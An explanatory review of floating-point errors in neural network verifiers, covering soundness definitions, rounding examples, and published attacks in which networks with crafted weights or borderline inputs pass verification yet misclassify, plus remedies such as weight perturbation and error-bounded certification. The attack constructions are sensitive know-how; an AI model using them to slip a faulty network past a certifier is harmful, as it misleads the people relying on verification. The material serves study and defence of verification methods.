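# Soundness of neural network verifiers: floating-point errors and proof-producing verification

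## What does a verifier promise, and where does rounding enter?

Neural network verification uses automated proof to establish that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some region. The program that looks for such a proof is called a verifier. The field grew out of the discovery that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Testing can find such failures but cannot show that none remain. A proof can rule them out, at least in the mathematical function it describes. However, a deployed network is a program that rounds almost every number it computes, and the verifier usually rounds too. Relying on a verified result therefore requires both that the verifier's proof is correct and that it applies to the network that actually runs.

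### The verification problem

Much of the work concerns ReLU networks, which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative result with zero. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values, the output is a list of scores, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

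The best-known property to verify is robustness. Take a network N, an input x and a distance ε. The network is robust at x when

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, class(N(x′)) = class(N(x)).

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Euclidean distance for ‖x − x′‖. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) mostly lets each pixel change by up to ε independently of the others. Properties other than robustness also consist of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, the region describes a situation in the air.

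In practice, a verifier searches for a violation. It checks whether any x′ satisfies both the constraint "x′ lies in the region" and the constraint "some other class scores at least as high as the class of x". If one does, the answer is SAT (satisfiable) and that x′ is a counterexample. If none does, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the property holds.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the class. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, relies on this. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so a tool that reports a violation must prove it (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). They run the network on the submitted input with a standard program, onnxruntime, and use that output instead of the one the tool reported.

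An UNSAT answer is a claim about every point of a region, so it gives the user no single input to run through the network as a check. Testing every point is infeasible. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, and letting each take just two values already gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, images. Unless the verifier issues a proof with its answer, as some now can, the user has to trust the program. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but when tools disagree, a wrong UNSAT answer is penalized only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

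A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when the property is false, and *complete* if it can prove every property that is true. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a program that always answers UNSAT (property proved) is complete. Achieving both is hard. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only a fraction of its queries.

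### Exact search and bound propagation

Exact search treats the network as a set of constraints and looks for a solution. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either active (its output equals its input) or inactive (its output is zero). *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search with a procedure for arithmetic. The solver extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the algorithm allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits into an active and an inactive case only when necessary.

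MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, passes the problem instead to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), that is, for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between L and U, with L < 0 < U. Then y = max(0, z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign over the region needs no switch a, so MIPVerify first computes ranges for the ReLU inputs and removes every switch it can. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that computation grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs that keep their switches. Even so, Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier, they found counterexamples for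 4.38% of the test images at ε = 0.1 and guaranteed robustness for the rest.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value each neuron can take. If the score of the right class minus the score of each other class has a range entirely above zero, the property holds; if a range reaches zero, the result is inconclusive. The simplest version, interval analysis, keeps only a lower and an upper bound per neuron and ignores how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, yet the intervals give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which keeps much of this dependence. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines (for the ReLU above, the upper line can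 run from (L, 0) to (U, U)) and carries the lines back through the layers until the output has bounds that are linear in the network's input. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which combines intervals with polyhedra to similar effect. These methods are incomplete because their enclosures are wider than the true ranges, but they are fast. Zhang and colleagues obtained a bound for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex could take several hours to find the nearest counterexample for a network of 300.

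Some verifiers now combine methods from both families. α,β-CROWN, which Kaulen and colleagues list in first place for 2025, splits a problem into cases, as exact search does, and runs bound propagation on each case.

### Floating-point numbers

All of this takes arithmetic for granted. Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point: a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that says where the point goes. The exact result of an operation often needs more digits than the format has, so the machine rounds it, normally to the nearest number that the format can represent. For a basic operation ∘ (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) the standard model of the error is

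fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where fl stands for the computed result. The constant u, the unit roundoff, equals 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significant binary digits.

| Format | Significant binary digits | u | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| float32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| float64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The formula fails when a result is too large for the format and overflows, typically to infinity. It also fails when a product or quotient is too close to zero and underflows. For underflow, Murray adds a separate absolute error of at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰ in float32.

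Float32 is the usual default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two mainstream machine-learning libraries, so a single operation in a typical network is off by at most one part in about 17 million. That sounds harmless. But a neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and for a sum of n products wᵢzᵢ the error can reach

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ|wᵢzᵢ|,

which is close to n·u·Σ|wᵢzᵢ| when n·u is small. The absolute values are what matter. If large positive and large negative terms cancel, the true sum may be tiny while the permitted error stays as large as before.

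The order of the additions matters too. In float64, working from left to right,

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Just above 2⁵³ the format can hold only even integers. The number 2⁵³ + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them, so the usual tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 2⁵³, and the subtraction gives 0. In the second order, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 1. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰, which also comes out as 0. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot) notes a smaller effect with everyday numbers: (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digits. The formula for a neuron does not specify an order of addition, so the order depends on the software and is often chosen for speed.

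Rounding can even falsify a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues use the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows. In float32, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but at an input about 0.000003 larger the computed value is 0.93749994. This happens because adding 1 to the larger input gives a denominator just above 16, where float32 numbers are twice as far apart as they are near 15. The denominator rounds up by enough to lower the quotient.

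### Interval arithmetic with outward rounding

A verifier that computes ranges can protect itself from its own rounding by always rounding a lower bound down and an upper bound up. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits. It has to add a number from [1.23, 1.24] to a number from [0.00678, 0.0123]. The exact range of the sum is

[1.23 + 0.00678, 1.24 + 0.0123] = [1.23678, 1.2523].

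Rounding both ends to the nearest three-digit number gives [1.24, 1.25], which excludes possible sums at both ends. A verifier that used this interval would claim to prove that the sum is always at least 1.24, although 1.23 + 0.00678 = 1.23678. Outward rounding gives [1.23, 1.26], which is wider than necessary but contains every possible sum. Rounding outward at every step therefore gives output ranges that are loose but safe.

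Rounding outward is slower and less convenient. Tsao and Talbot note that PyTorch does not let a program control the rounding direction, so PyRAT, one of the few verifiers that round outward, guarantees that its results account for rounding errors on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors (GPUs).

### Three computations that can disagree

A verified result involves three calculations. The first is the *real-arithmetic network*, the ideal function computed with exact real numbers, which appears in the definitions and most soundness proofs. The second is the *deployed network*, the program that runs, with its particular number format, order of operations, software and hardware. The third is the verifier's own calculation.

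Because a verifier rounds, its calculations can differ from those of the real-arithmetic network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, report that the SMT solvers used for neural networks all work in inexact floating point for efficiency, and that MILP solvers typically do too. A "complete" method may therefore return a wrong UNSAT because of its own rounding errors, even if its mathematics is correct.

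The deployed network differs from the real-arithmetic network for the same reason, and the function it computes depends on the implementation. Jia and Rinard considered five implementations of convolution (the sliding-filter operation of image networks) that come with PyTorch, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs. On the MNIST test images, the implementations showed different rounding errors after the first layer. The weights alone therefore do not determine what the network computes. The file that a verifier reads does not determine it either, since Manino and colleagues find that exchange formats such as ONNX leave out too many details of the implementation. Even the easy check of a counterexample covers only one implementation, so an input that changes the class under onnxruntime may not change it on the phone or the aircraft computer.

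These gaps call for two notions of soundness. Suppose a verifier declares that property P holds on a region D.

- *Theoretical soundness* requires that the real-arithmetic network satisfy P at every point of D.
- *Practical soundness* requires that the deployed network satisfy P at every input in D that its number format can represent, under every order of operations it may use.

The second requirement concerns the network as it is computed in practice, with the associative operations in any order. Zombori and colleagues call this the more appropriate and more ambitious object of verification.

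Neither requirement implies the other. The sum from the previous example shows how the first can hold without the second. A verifier with outward rounding that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right obtains the interval [1, 1], which is exact in real arithmetic. A deployed network that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the network's order, outward rounding would have produced [0, 2], which contains both answers, but a verifier seldom knows the order. The second can hold without the first because a real-arithmetic network may violate P only at points between representable inputs, which the deployed network never receives.

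Most soundness claims in this field are of the first kind. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and four other well-known verifiers that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own computation. For these tools, even theoretical soundness is a property of the algorithm on paper, not of the running program. Researchers have built networks that pass such a verifier and then violate the property it verified.

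## Can a network that passed verification still fail?

A verified network can still fail, even if nobody has tampered with it. Jia and Rinard trained two small image classifiers for robustness, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and did not alter the weights afterwards. The networks were provably robust for 94.63% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 and for 44.73% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255. Jia and Rinard then attacked each network, starting from 32 of the images that MIPVerify had proved robust.

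### Borderline images

The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest other score. For most images with a robustness proof, even the smallest margin in the region is far larger than the rounding error of a float32 network, so rounding cannot change the class. An attack therefore needs an image whose smallest margin is barely above zero. Jia and Rinard prove that such images exist. The smallest margin changes continuously as the image at the centre of the region changes. It is positive around a robust image and negative around an image of another class, so somewhere between the two it takes any given small positive value.

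They also observed that rounding is irregular at this scale. Changing a single pixel by less than a millionth made the scores jump about, even though no ReLU switched between active and inactive. The attack uses these jumps in three steps.

1. Multiply every pixel by a factor below 1, which dims the image, and search for the point where MIPVerify only just declares it robust. A factor smaller by less than 10⁻⁷ must already make the proof fail.
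2. Use MIPVerify to find the input within ε of the dimmed image that has the smallest margin, to within about 10⁻⁷.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that input, run the real PyTorch implementation, and keep each change that lowers the margin. The input must stay within ε of the dimmed image. If the margin falls below zero, the network has changed its answer at an input where MIPVerify had ruled this out.

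Jia and Rinard repeated the attack for each of PyTorch's five implementations of convolution, which made 320 cases. They succeeded in 82.

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
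| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the successes. The 238 failures are weak evidence of safety. The third step worked in all 35 cases that began with a margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and in 18 of those the margin was already negative when the search began. Most of the other cases began further from the boundary because MIPVerify ran out of time in the second step or its arithmetic differed from the implementation's.

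One objection to Jia and Rinard's attack is that nobody asked for a proof about a dimmed image. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) point out that the misclassified inputs lie outside the region certified around the original photograph. They attacked unaltered MNIST test images instead. For each image they found a nearby misclassified input, measured its distance, and asked a verifier to prove robustness at exactly that distance. An MILP-based verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on a normally trained network. β-CROWN, a bounding method used in α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a tiny two-class network. These are still borderline cases, because Jin and colleagues chose the distance to suit each image, whereas Jia and Rinard had adjusted the image to suit a given distance. Jin and colleagues also measured the distances in floating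 point, so some of the misclassified inputs may lie just outside the region.

Loose bounds give a verifier some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its wide ranges include zero whenever the true margin is tiny. That protection disappears if the attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which one score is fixed at 10⁻⁷ and the other, in exact arithmetic, is zero throughout the region. To save time, verifiers such as CROWN multiply the weight matrices of layers whose ReLUs are always active, and the merged matrix gives slightly different results from running the layers one by one. CROWN certified the network as robust, yet Jia and Rinard found misclassified inputs for all five implementations.

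### Would a slightly larger ε help?

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger region than one claims, for example proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, does not guarantee that the claim holds. Still, this remedy would probably have stopped most of their own attacks on the trained networks. Those attacks relied on margins of around a millionth at the edge of the region, and stepping back from the edge usually raises the margin by more than that.

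It is hard to choose how far to step back, because the extra distance has to exceed the rounding error, and a verifier that ignores rounding gives no bound on that error. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with weights of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and with inputs and a bias of 3.3 × 10⁹, for which the computed robust distance can be off by about 1,000. Subtracting 0.1 from that distance would not cover the error. The example is extreme, since the robust distance itself exceeds 10¹⁶, but it shows that no single allowance suits every network. The allowance can fall short by much more for networks designed to mislead the verifier.

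### A sum that the solver gets wrong

Zombori and colleagues designed networks that pass verification but still fail. In the simplest one, a neuron receives an input that can reach ω − ω + 1, where ω is 2⁵⁴ or more. The exact value is 1, and the deployed network also gets 1, assuming it adds the bias (the 1) last. A MILP solver, however, rearranges its constraints in ways that the user can neither see nor control. If it computes ω + 1 − ω, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The neuron then appears to be off for every input, so the solver finds no sign that part of the input range belongs to a different class.

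They ran MIPVerify on this network with three solvers, the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source GLPK. They tried 17 values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, each with 500 random values of another weight. None of the three solvers found a counterexample in any of the 8,500 settings, although about half of the input range belonged to the other class. The verified region already covered every valid input, so a larger ε could not have helped.

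Zombori and colleagues then added a sum of this kind to the MNIST classifier on which MIPVerify had found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images at ε = 0.1. MIPVerify reported the same 4.38% for the altered classifier, but the true figure was 100%. Each image had a misclassified input about 0.05 away, half the verified distance, so claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 would also have been false.

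In Jia and Rinard's attack, it is hard to say whether the verifier or the deployed network was further from the exact result. In this case, by contrast, the real-arithmetic network and the deployed network agree, and the verifier is wrong about both, so it lacks even theoretical soundness.

Ordinary testing found errors that the proof missed. Two standard programs that search for misclassified inputs found them for the altered classifier, one for more than 30% of images and the other for more than 90%. However, Zombori and colleagues could also build a version that both programs missed. They also ran preliminary checks on other verifiers. RefinePoly, which combines DeepPoly with a MILP solver, wrongly certified 33 of 980 images. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, was right about the simple network in every setting they tried, but it could not process the MNIST classifier.

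The proposed defence is to change every weight slightly at random before verification, for instance by up to one part in 10⁹. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel. For ω = 2⁵⁴ they typically differ by millions, so it no longer matters whether the solver loses the 1. In about half of the random draws the difference is negative, which turns the neuron off permanently and makes the network harmless. In the other half the neuron still works, but its effect is now large enough for the verifier to detect.

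Normal networks tolerate this treatment well. With changes of one part in 10⁹ or in 10⁶, the unaltered classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%, and MIPVerify gave the same verdict as before on every test image. On the small constructed networks, MIPVerify with Gurobi found the true behaviour in every case where the neuron still worked. The altered MNIST classifier was harder:

| Largest relative change to a weight | Test images for which MIPVerify found the true behaviour |
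|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 75.85% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 91.03% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 98.3% |

Even with the best setting, 1.7% of the images still had a false proof. Zombori and colleagues suggest repeating the verification with new random changes, or approving the changed network in place of the original. Either option makes this attack harder but leaves the solver's arithmetic unreliable, and they expect that other numerical attacks exist.

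### A correct proof about the wrong network

Suppose that a verifier handles its own rounding perfectly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this is still not enough. Their central example is a sum of 514 numbers in float64:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, with 512 ones.

When the sum is evaluated from left to right, the ones add up to 512. Adding 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 512, which float64 can represent exactly because it is even, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 512. No step needs rounding, so interval analysis in this order returns [512, 512] even with outward rounding. This is also the correct answer for the real-arithmetic network.

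Suppose the deployed network starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones to it one at a time. Rounding removes each one, so after 512 additions the total is still 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0. A network whose behaviour depends on whether this sum is zero can satisfy a property in exact arithmetic and violate it when it runs. The verifier's proof is then correct for the exact-arithmetic network but does not apply to the deployed one, so the verifier is theoretically sound but not practically sound.

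Szász and colleagues generalize the example into results about sums. Proposition 6.1 states that interval analysis always encloses the exact result, whatever order it adds the terms in. If it uses the order that gives the deployed network's smallest possible result, its lower bound also holds for every other order. If it uses the order that gives the largest, its upper bound does too. A verifier can therefore be practically sound if it is given the one fixed order its network uses.

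There is no such assurance when the order of the network's additions is unknown. Proposition 6.2 states that if the network may add in any order, then for every fixed rounding mode there are inputs and a verifier's order for which interval analysis misses a result the network can produce. For example, in the usual rounding mode, interval analysis that adds 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ gives only the value 2⁵³ + 2, but a network that adds 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 gets 2⁵³.

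Sorting the numbers is not a reliable way to find the worst order. Proposition 6.3 shows that adding them from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always give the smallest result. Take 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25. Adding from the largest down rounds up three times and gives 2⁵³ + 6, whereas adding the small numbers first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general, but they do not prove it. DeepPoly and CROWN have the same problem, because their linear bounds reduce to intervals on a plain sum of constants. A separate proof covers DeepZ, a related verifier that adds extra error terms to its intervals.

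They then tested ten verifier configurations on MNIST classifiers that misclassify almost everything when a particular sum comes out differently. The precision test uses ω + 1 − ω, which for ω = 2²⁴ is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. Three further tests depend on the order of addition. In the easiest of these, left-to-right interval analysis covers every possible result. The hardest is the sum with 512 ones, where the interval contains 0 only if the verifier adds 2⁵³ first or second. The verifiers examined 100 images, and the original classifier was robust on 97 of them. "Found" means that the verifier correctly certified none of the 100 images on the altered network.

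| Verifier | Precision | Easiest order test | Middle order test | Hardest order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | found | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (three configurations) | missed | found | missed | missed |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed |
| DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

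Only the DeepPoly and DeepZ failures support the main argument, because those verifiers account for rounding error. The β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN programs ignore it, so they would have no firm guarantee even for the real-arithmetic network. The precision failures look easier to avoid than the others, because a user who knows the deployed format can in principle verify for that format, whereas the order of addition is usually much harder to find out.

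It also changes easily. Szász and colleagues ran the altered classifiers in eight settings, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Accuracy on the easiest order test fell from 98.11% to 0.11% in five of the eight settings, and in some cases changing the batch size alone was enough to cause the drop. The middle test failed in one setting. The hardest failed in none, so the arithmetic permits its wrong result, but nobody has yet seen it in these environments.

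The weight changes proposed in 2021 would probably make these sums harmless too. Changes of one part in 10⁹ would usually make the two copies of 2⁵³ differ by millions, far more than the 512 that can be lost by adding in a bad order. But a buyer would have to know to make these changes, and the verifier would still be as unsound as before.

### Which threats are realistic?

An attacker who can only choose inputs for a fixed, honestly trained network gains little from rounding. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, found that the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the class assigned to an unchanged input, sometimes only once in a thousand identical runs. This happened only to inputs extremely close to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs in float64, no order they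 tried changed the class of an input more than about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary. On standard benchmarks for graph networks, they estimate that ignoring such effects overstates robustness by up to 4.6%. Murray, too, found no false certificates for unaltered test images at standard distances in normally trained networks.

Lower precision weakens this reassurance. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied how many texts the computer processed together. In 226,104 comparisons at float32, no label changed and no probability moved by as much as 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, varying the number of texts moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points. Labels still flipped only where the two leading classes were nearly tied, but when errors are that large, many more inputs are close enough to a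 tie to flip.

Failures are more serious when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, who chooses the weights and may also choose the software that runs them. Zombori and colleagues consider an authority that certifies AI systems, and Jia and Rinard consider a company that accepts or rejects outside networks according to their verified robustness. Failures in these cases can affect every image, not just near ties, while accuracy on ordinary tests stays normal. Szász and colleagues concede that the huge weights in their own networks are easy to spot, so a buyer would catch crude attacks like these by inspecting the weights, but not from the verifier's answer alone.

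## Can a verifier account for the arithmetic the network really uses?

A verifier can account for rounding by making its ranges wide enough to contain every result the deployed network could produce. The necessary width depends on the number format and the order of the additions. With wider ranges, the verifier can prove fewer properties, so methods differ in which arithmetic they cover and which properties they can no longer prove.

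### Coefficients that absorb rounding

DeepZ and DeepPoly take their treatment of rounding from the analysis of avionics software. Miné (2004), in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, wanted to show that no calculation in such software could overflow or divide by zero. The method replaces each floating-point expression with a linear formula over the real numbers, whose coefficients are intervals. The float32 sum of x and y becomes

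[1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³]·x + [1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³]·y + [−2⁻¹⁴⁹, 2⁻¹⁴⁹].

The margin of 2⁻²³ is twice the unit roundoff because it must cover rounding up, down and towards zero as well as to the nearest number. The last interval covers underflow. Since the formula is over real numbers, an analyser can safely rearrange it and cancel terms. For a longer expression, the method adds an error for each operation, in the order the program performs them. The result holds for every rounding mode, but only for that order.

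The floating-point format matters too. Plain interval analysis has no explicit error term and allows for rounding only by rounding its own bounds outward. Miné points out that it becomes unsound if it runs in a more precise format than the program. The precision test in the previous section relies on such a mismatch. The linear formula avoids this problem because its error terms are based on the program's format, whatever format the analyser uses.

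Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly gives every neuron a lower and an upper linear bound whose coefficients are intervals rounded outward. The upper line over a ReLU has slope U/(U − L), which floating point can rarely represent exactly, so DeepPoly encloses the slope in a small interval. Rounding also complicates carrying the bounds back through the layers, where DeepPoly uses a neuron's lower or upper line depending on the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient's interval contains zero, the sign is uncertain, and DeepPoly uses the neuron's numerical range instead, which is safe but looser.

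DeepZ, from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), describes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. It again uses intervals for the coefficients, and it adds further error values because floating-point addition is not associative. Even with this extra work, DeepZ handled fairly large networks. On an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to verify, it proved robustness for 97% of the images at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds per image on average.

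*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, and claims that its results cover all rounding modes and orders of operations. GPUPoly moves each term of a sum outward to the next representable number before adding it. This protection doubles the memory required, more than doubles the number of operations and prevents the use of standard libraries for matrix arithmetic.

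However, one step per term is too little for the worst sums. For the previous section's sum of 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, the extra steps widen the analysis's interval from [512, 512] to [508, 517] if it adds from left to right in float64. A network that starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones still gets 0, which is outside that interval.

The group that constructed this sum is working on a remedy. In *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2026) announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which handle changes in the order of addition and can bound the errors the group's attacks exploit. In February 2026 the group was still preparing the work for publication, and Szász did not describe the algorithm or its running time.

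### When a cautious check is not cautious enough

Murray works with a different kind of method, Lipschitz-based certification. It relies on a number L, the Lipschitz constant of the margin: if the input moves by some distance, the margin changes by at most L times that distance. An image is therefore robust if

margin at x > L·ε

for every competing class. The certifier computes L once per network and pair of classes, from the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector). After that, each image takes milliseconds.

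The computed L is usually much larger than necessary, so the check rejects many robust images. Murray tested whether this caution also compensates for the network's rounding errors, using the formally verified certifier of Tobler, Syeda and Murray. That certifier computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

The search started from test images, crossed the decision boundary and then closed in on it. It quickly found 30 false certificates for each of three float32 classifiers, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The distances ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the standard ε values of 0.141 to 0.3 for these networks. When the same networks ran in float16, the distances rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. As noted earlier, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for the float32 networks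 at the standard values of ε.

That changed when Murray added biases to the MNIST network, which had none. Murray gave every neuron in the last hidden layer a bias of one million, and gave the output layer biases that cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic the network behaves almost as before, and L stays the same because it does not depend on the biases. In float32, however, the output layer now adds up very large products and makes correspondingly large rounding errors. The output biases cancel the large values but leave the errors, which are about a million times larger than in the original network.

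The altered network's accuracy was 98.33%, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another 8-bit image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the approved CIFAR-10 images. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

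### Adding the rounding error to the check

Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount no matter how close their inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant L, however large, holds for the deployed network. Murray keeps the constant of the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds how far the deployed network's output can differ from that network's output.

The classical error bound for a sum of n products, given earlier, uses the factor γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 and holds for every order of addition. For the 514 numbers in the sum with 512 ones, it allows an error of about 1,028 on either side of the exact result, 512, so it includes the 0 that GPUPoly's widening misses.

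Let Dₖ be a bound on the total deviation after layer k, valid for every input within ε of x. The network receives the input exactly, so D₀ = 0, and then

Dₖ = αₖ·Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ.

The factor αₖ is the most that layer k can magnify an error from earlier layers, and is close to the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix. The term βₖ is the new error made in layer k. It is roughly γₙ times the largest possible size of the layer's input, times the spectral norm of the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Before applying the formula to a layer, the certifier checks that nothing in that layer can overflow.

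After the last hidden layer, a similar calculation bounds the error in the margin. The new check is

observed margin at x > L·ε + E(centre) + E(region).

Both error terms are necessary. The observed margin at x comes from the deployed network and may exceed the exact margin there by up to E(centre). The exact margin can fall by up to L·ε between x and another input x′ in the region. At x′, the deployed network's margin may be lower than the exact one by up to E(region). If the observed margin is larger than the sum of these three amounts, the deployed network must give x′ the same answer as x.

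This method fails at low precision because γₙ becomes too large. In an MNIST network, each neuron in the first layer adds 784 products, one per pixel. In float32, γ₇₈₄ is about 784 × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.00005. In float16 it is (1 + 2⁻¹¹)⁷⁸⁴ − 1, or about 0.47, so the permitted error is almost half the total size of the terms, before later layers magnify it. In bfloat16 it would be about 20. Murray's certifier approved no images in float16. This worst case assumes that the additions happen in float16. The theory does not yet model accelerators that multiply in float16 but add in float32, which should give much smaller errors.

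### What the guarantee costs

The method is usable in float32. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified as robust, first without and then with an allowance for rounding. HIGGS is a particle-physics task with 28 numerical inputs, and the two EMNIST networks recognise handwritten characters.

| Network | ε | No allowance | Float32 allowance | Allowance reduced by float64 measurements |
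|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The last column uses an extra run of the network in float64. At the centre x, Murray measures the difference between the last hidden layer's float32 and float64 values, and adds the small worst-case error of the float64 run. A single run cannot measure the error throughout the region, but the float64 run shows the actual size of the values inside the network, and smaller values allow a smaller βₖ.

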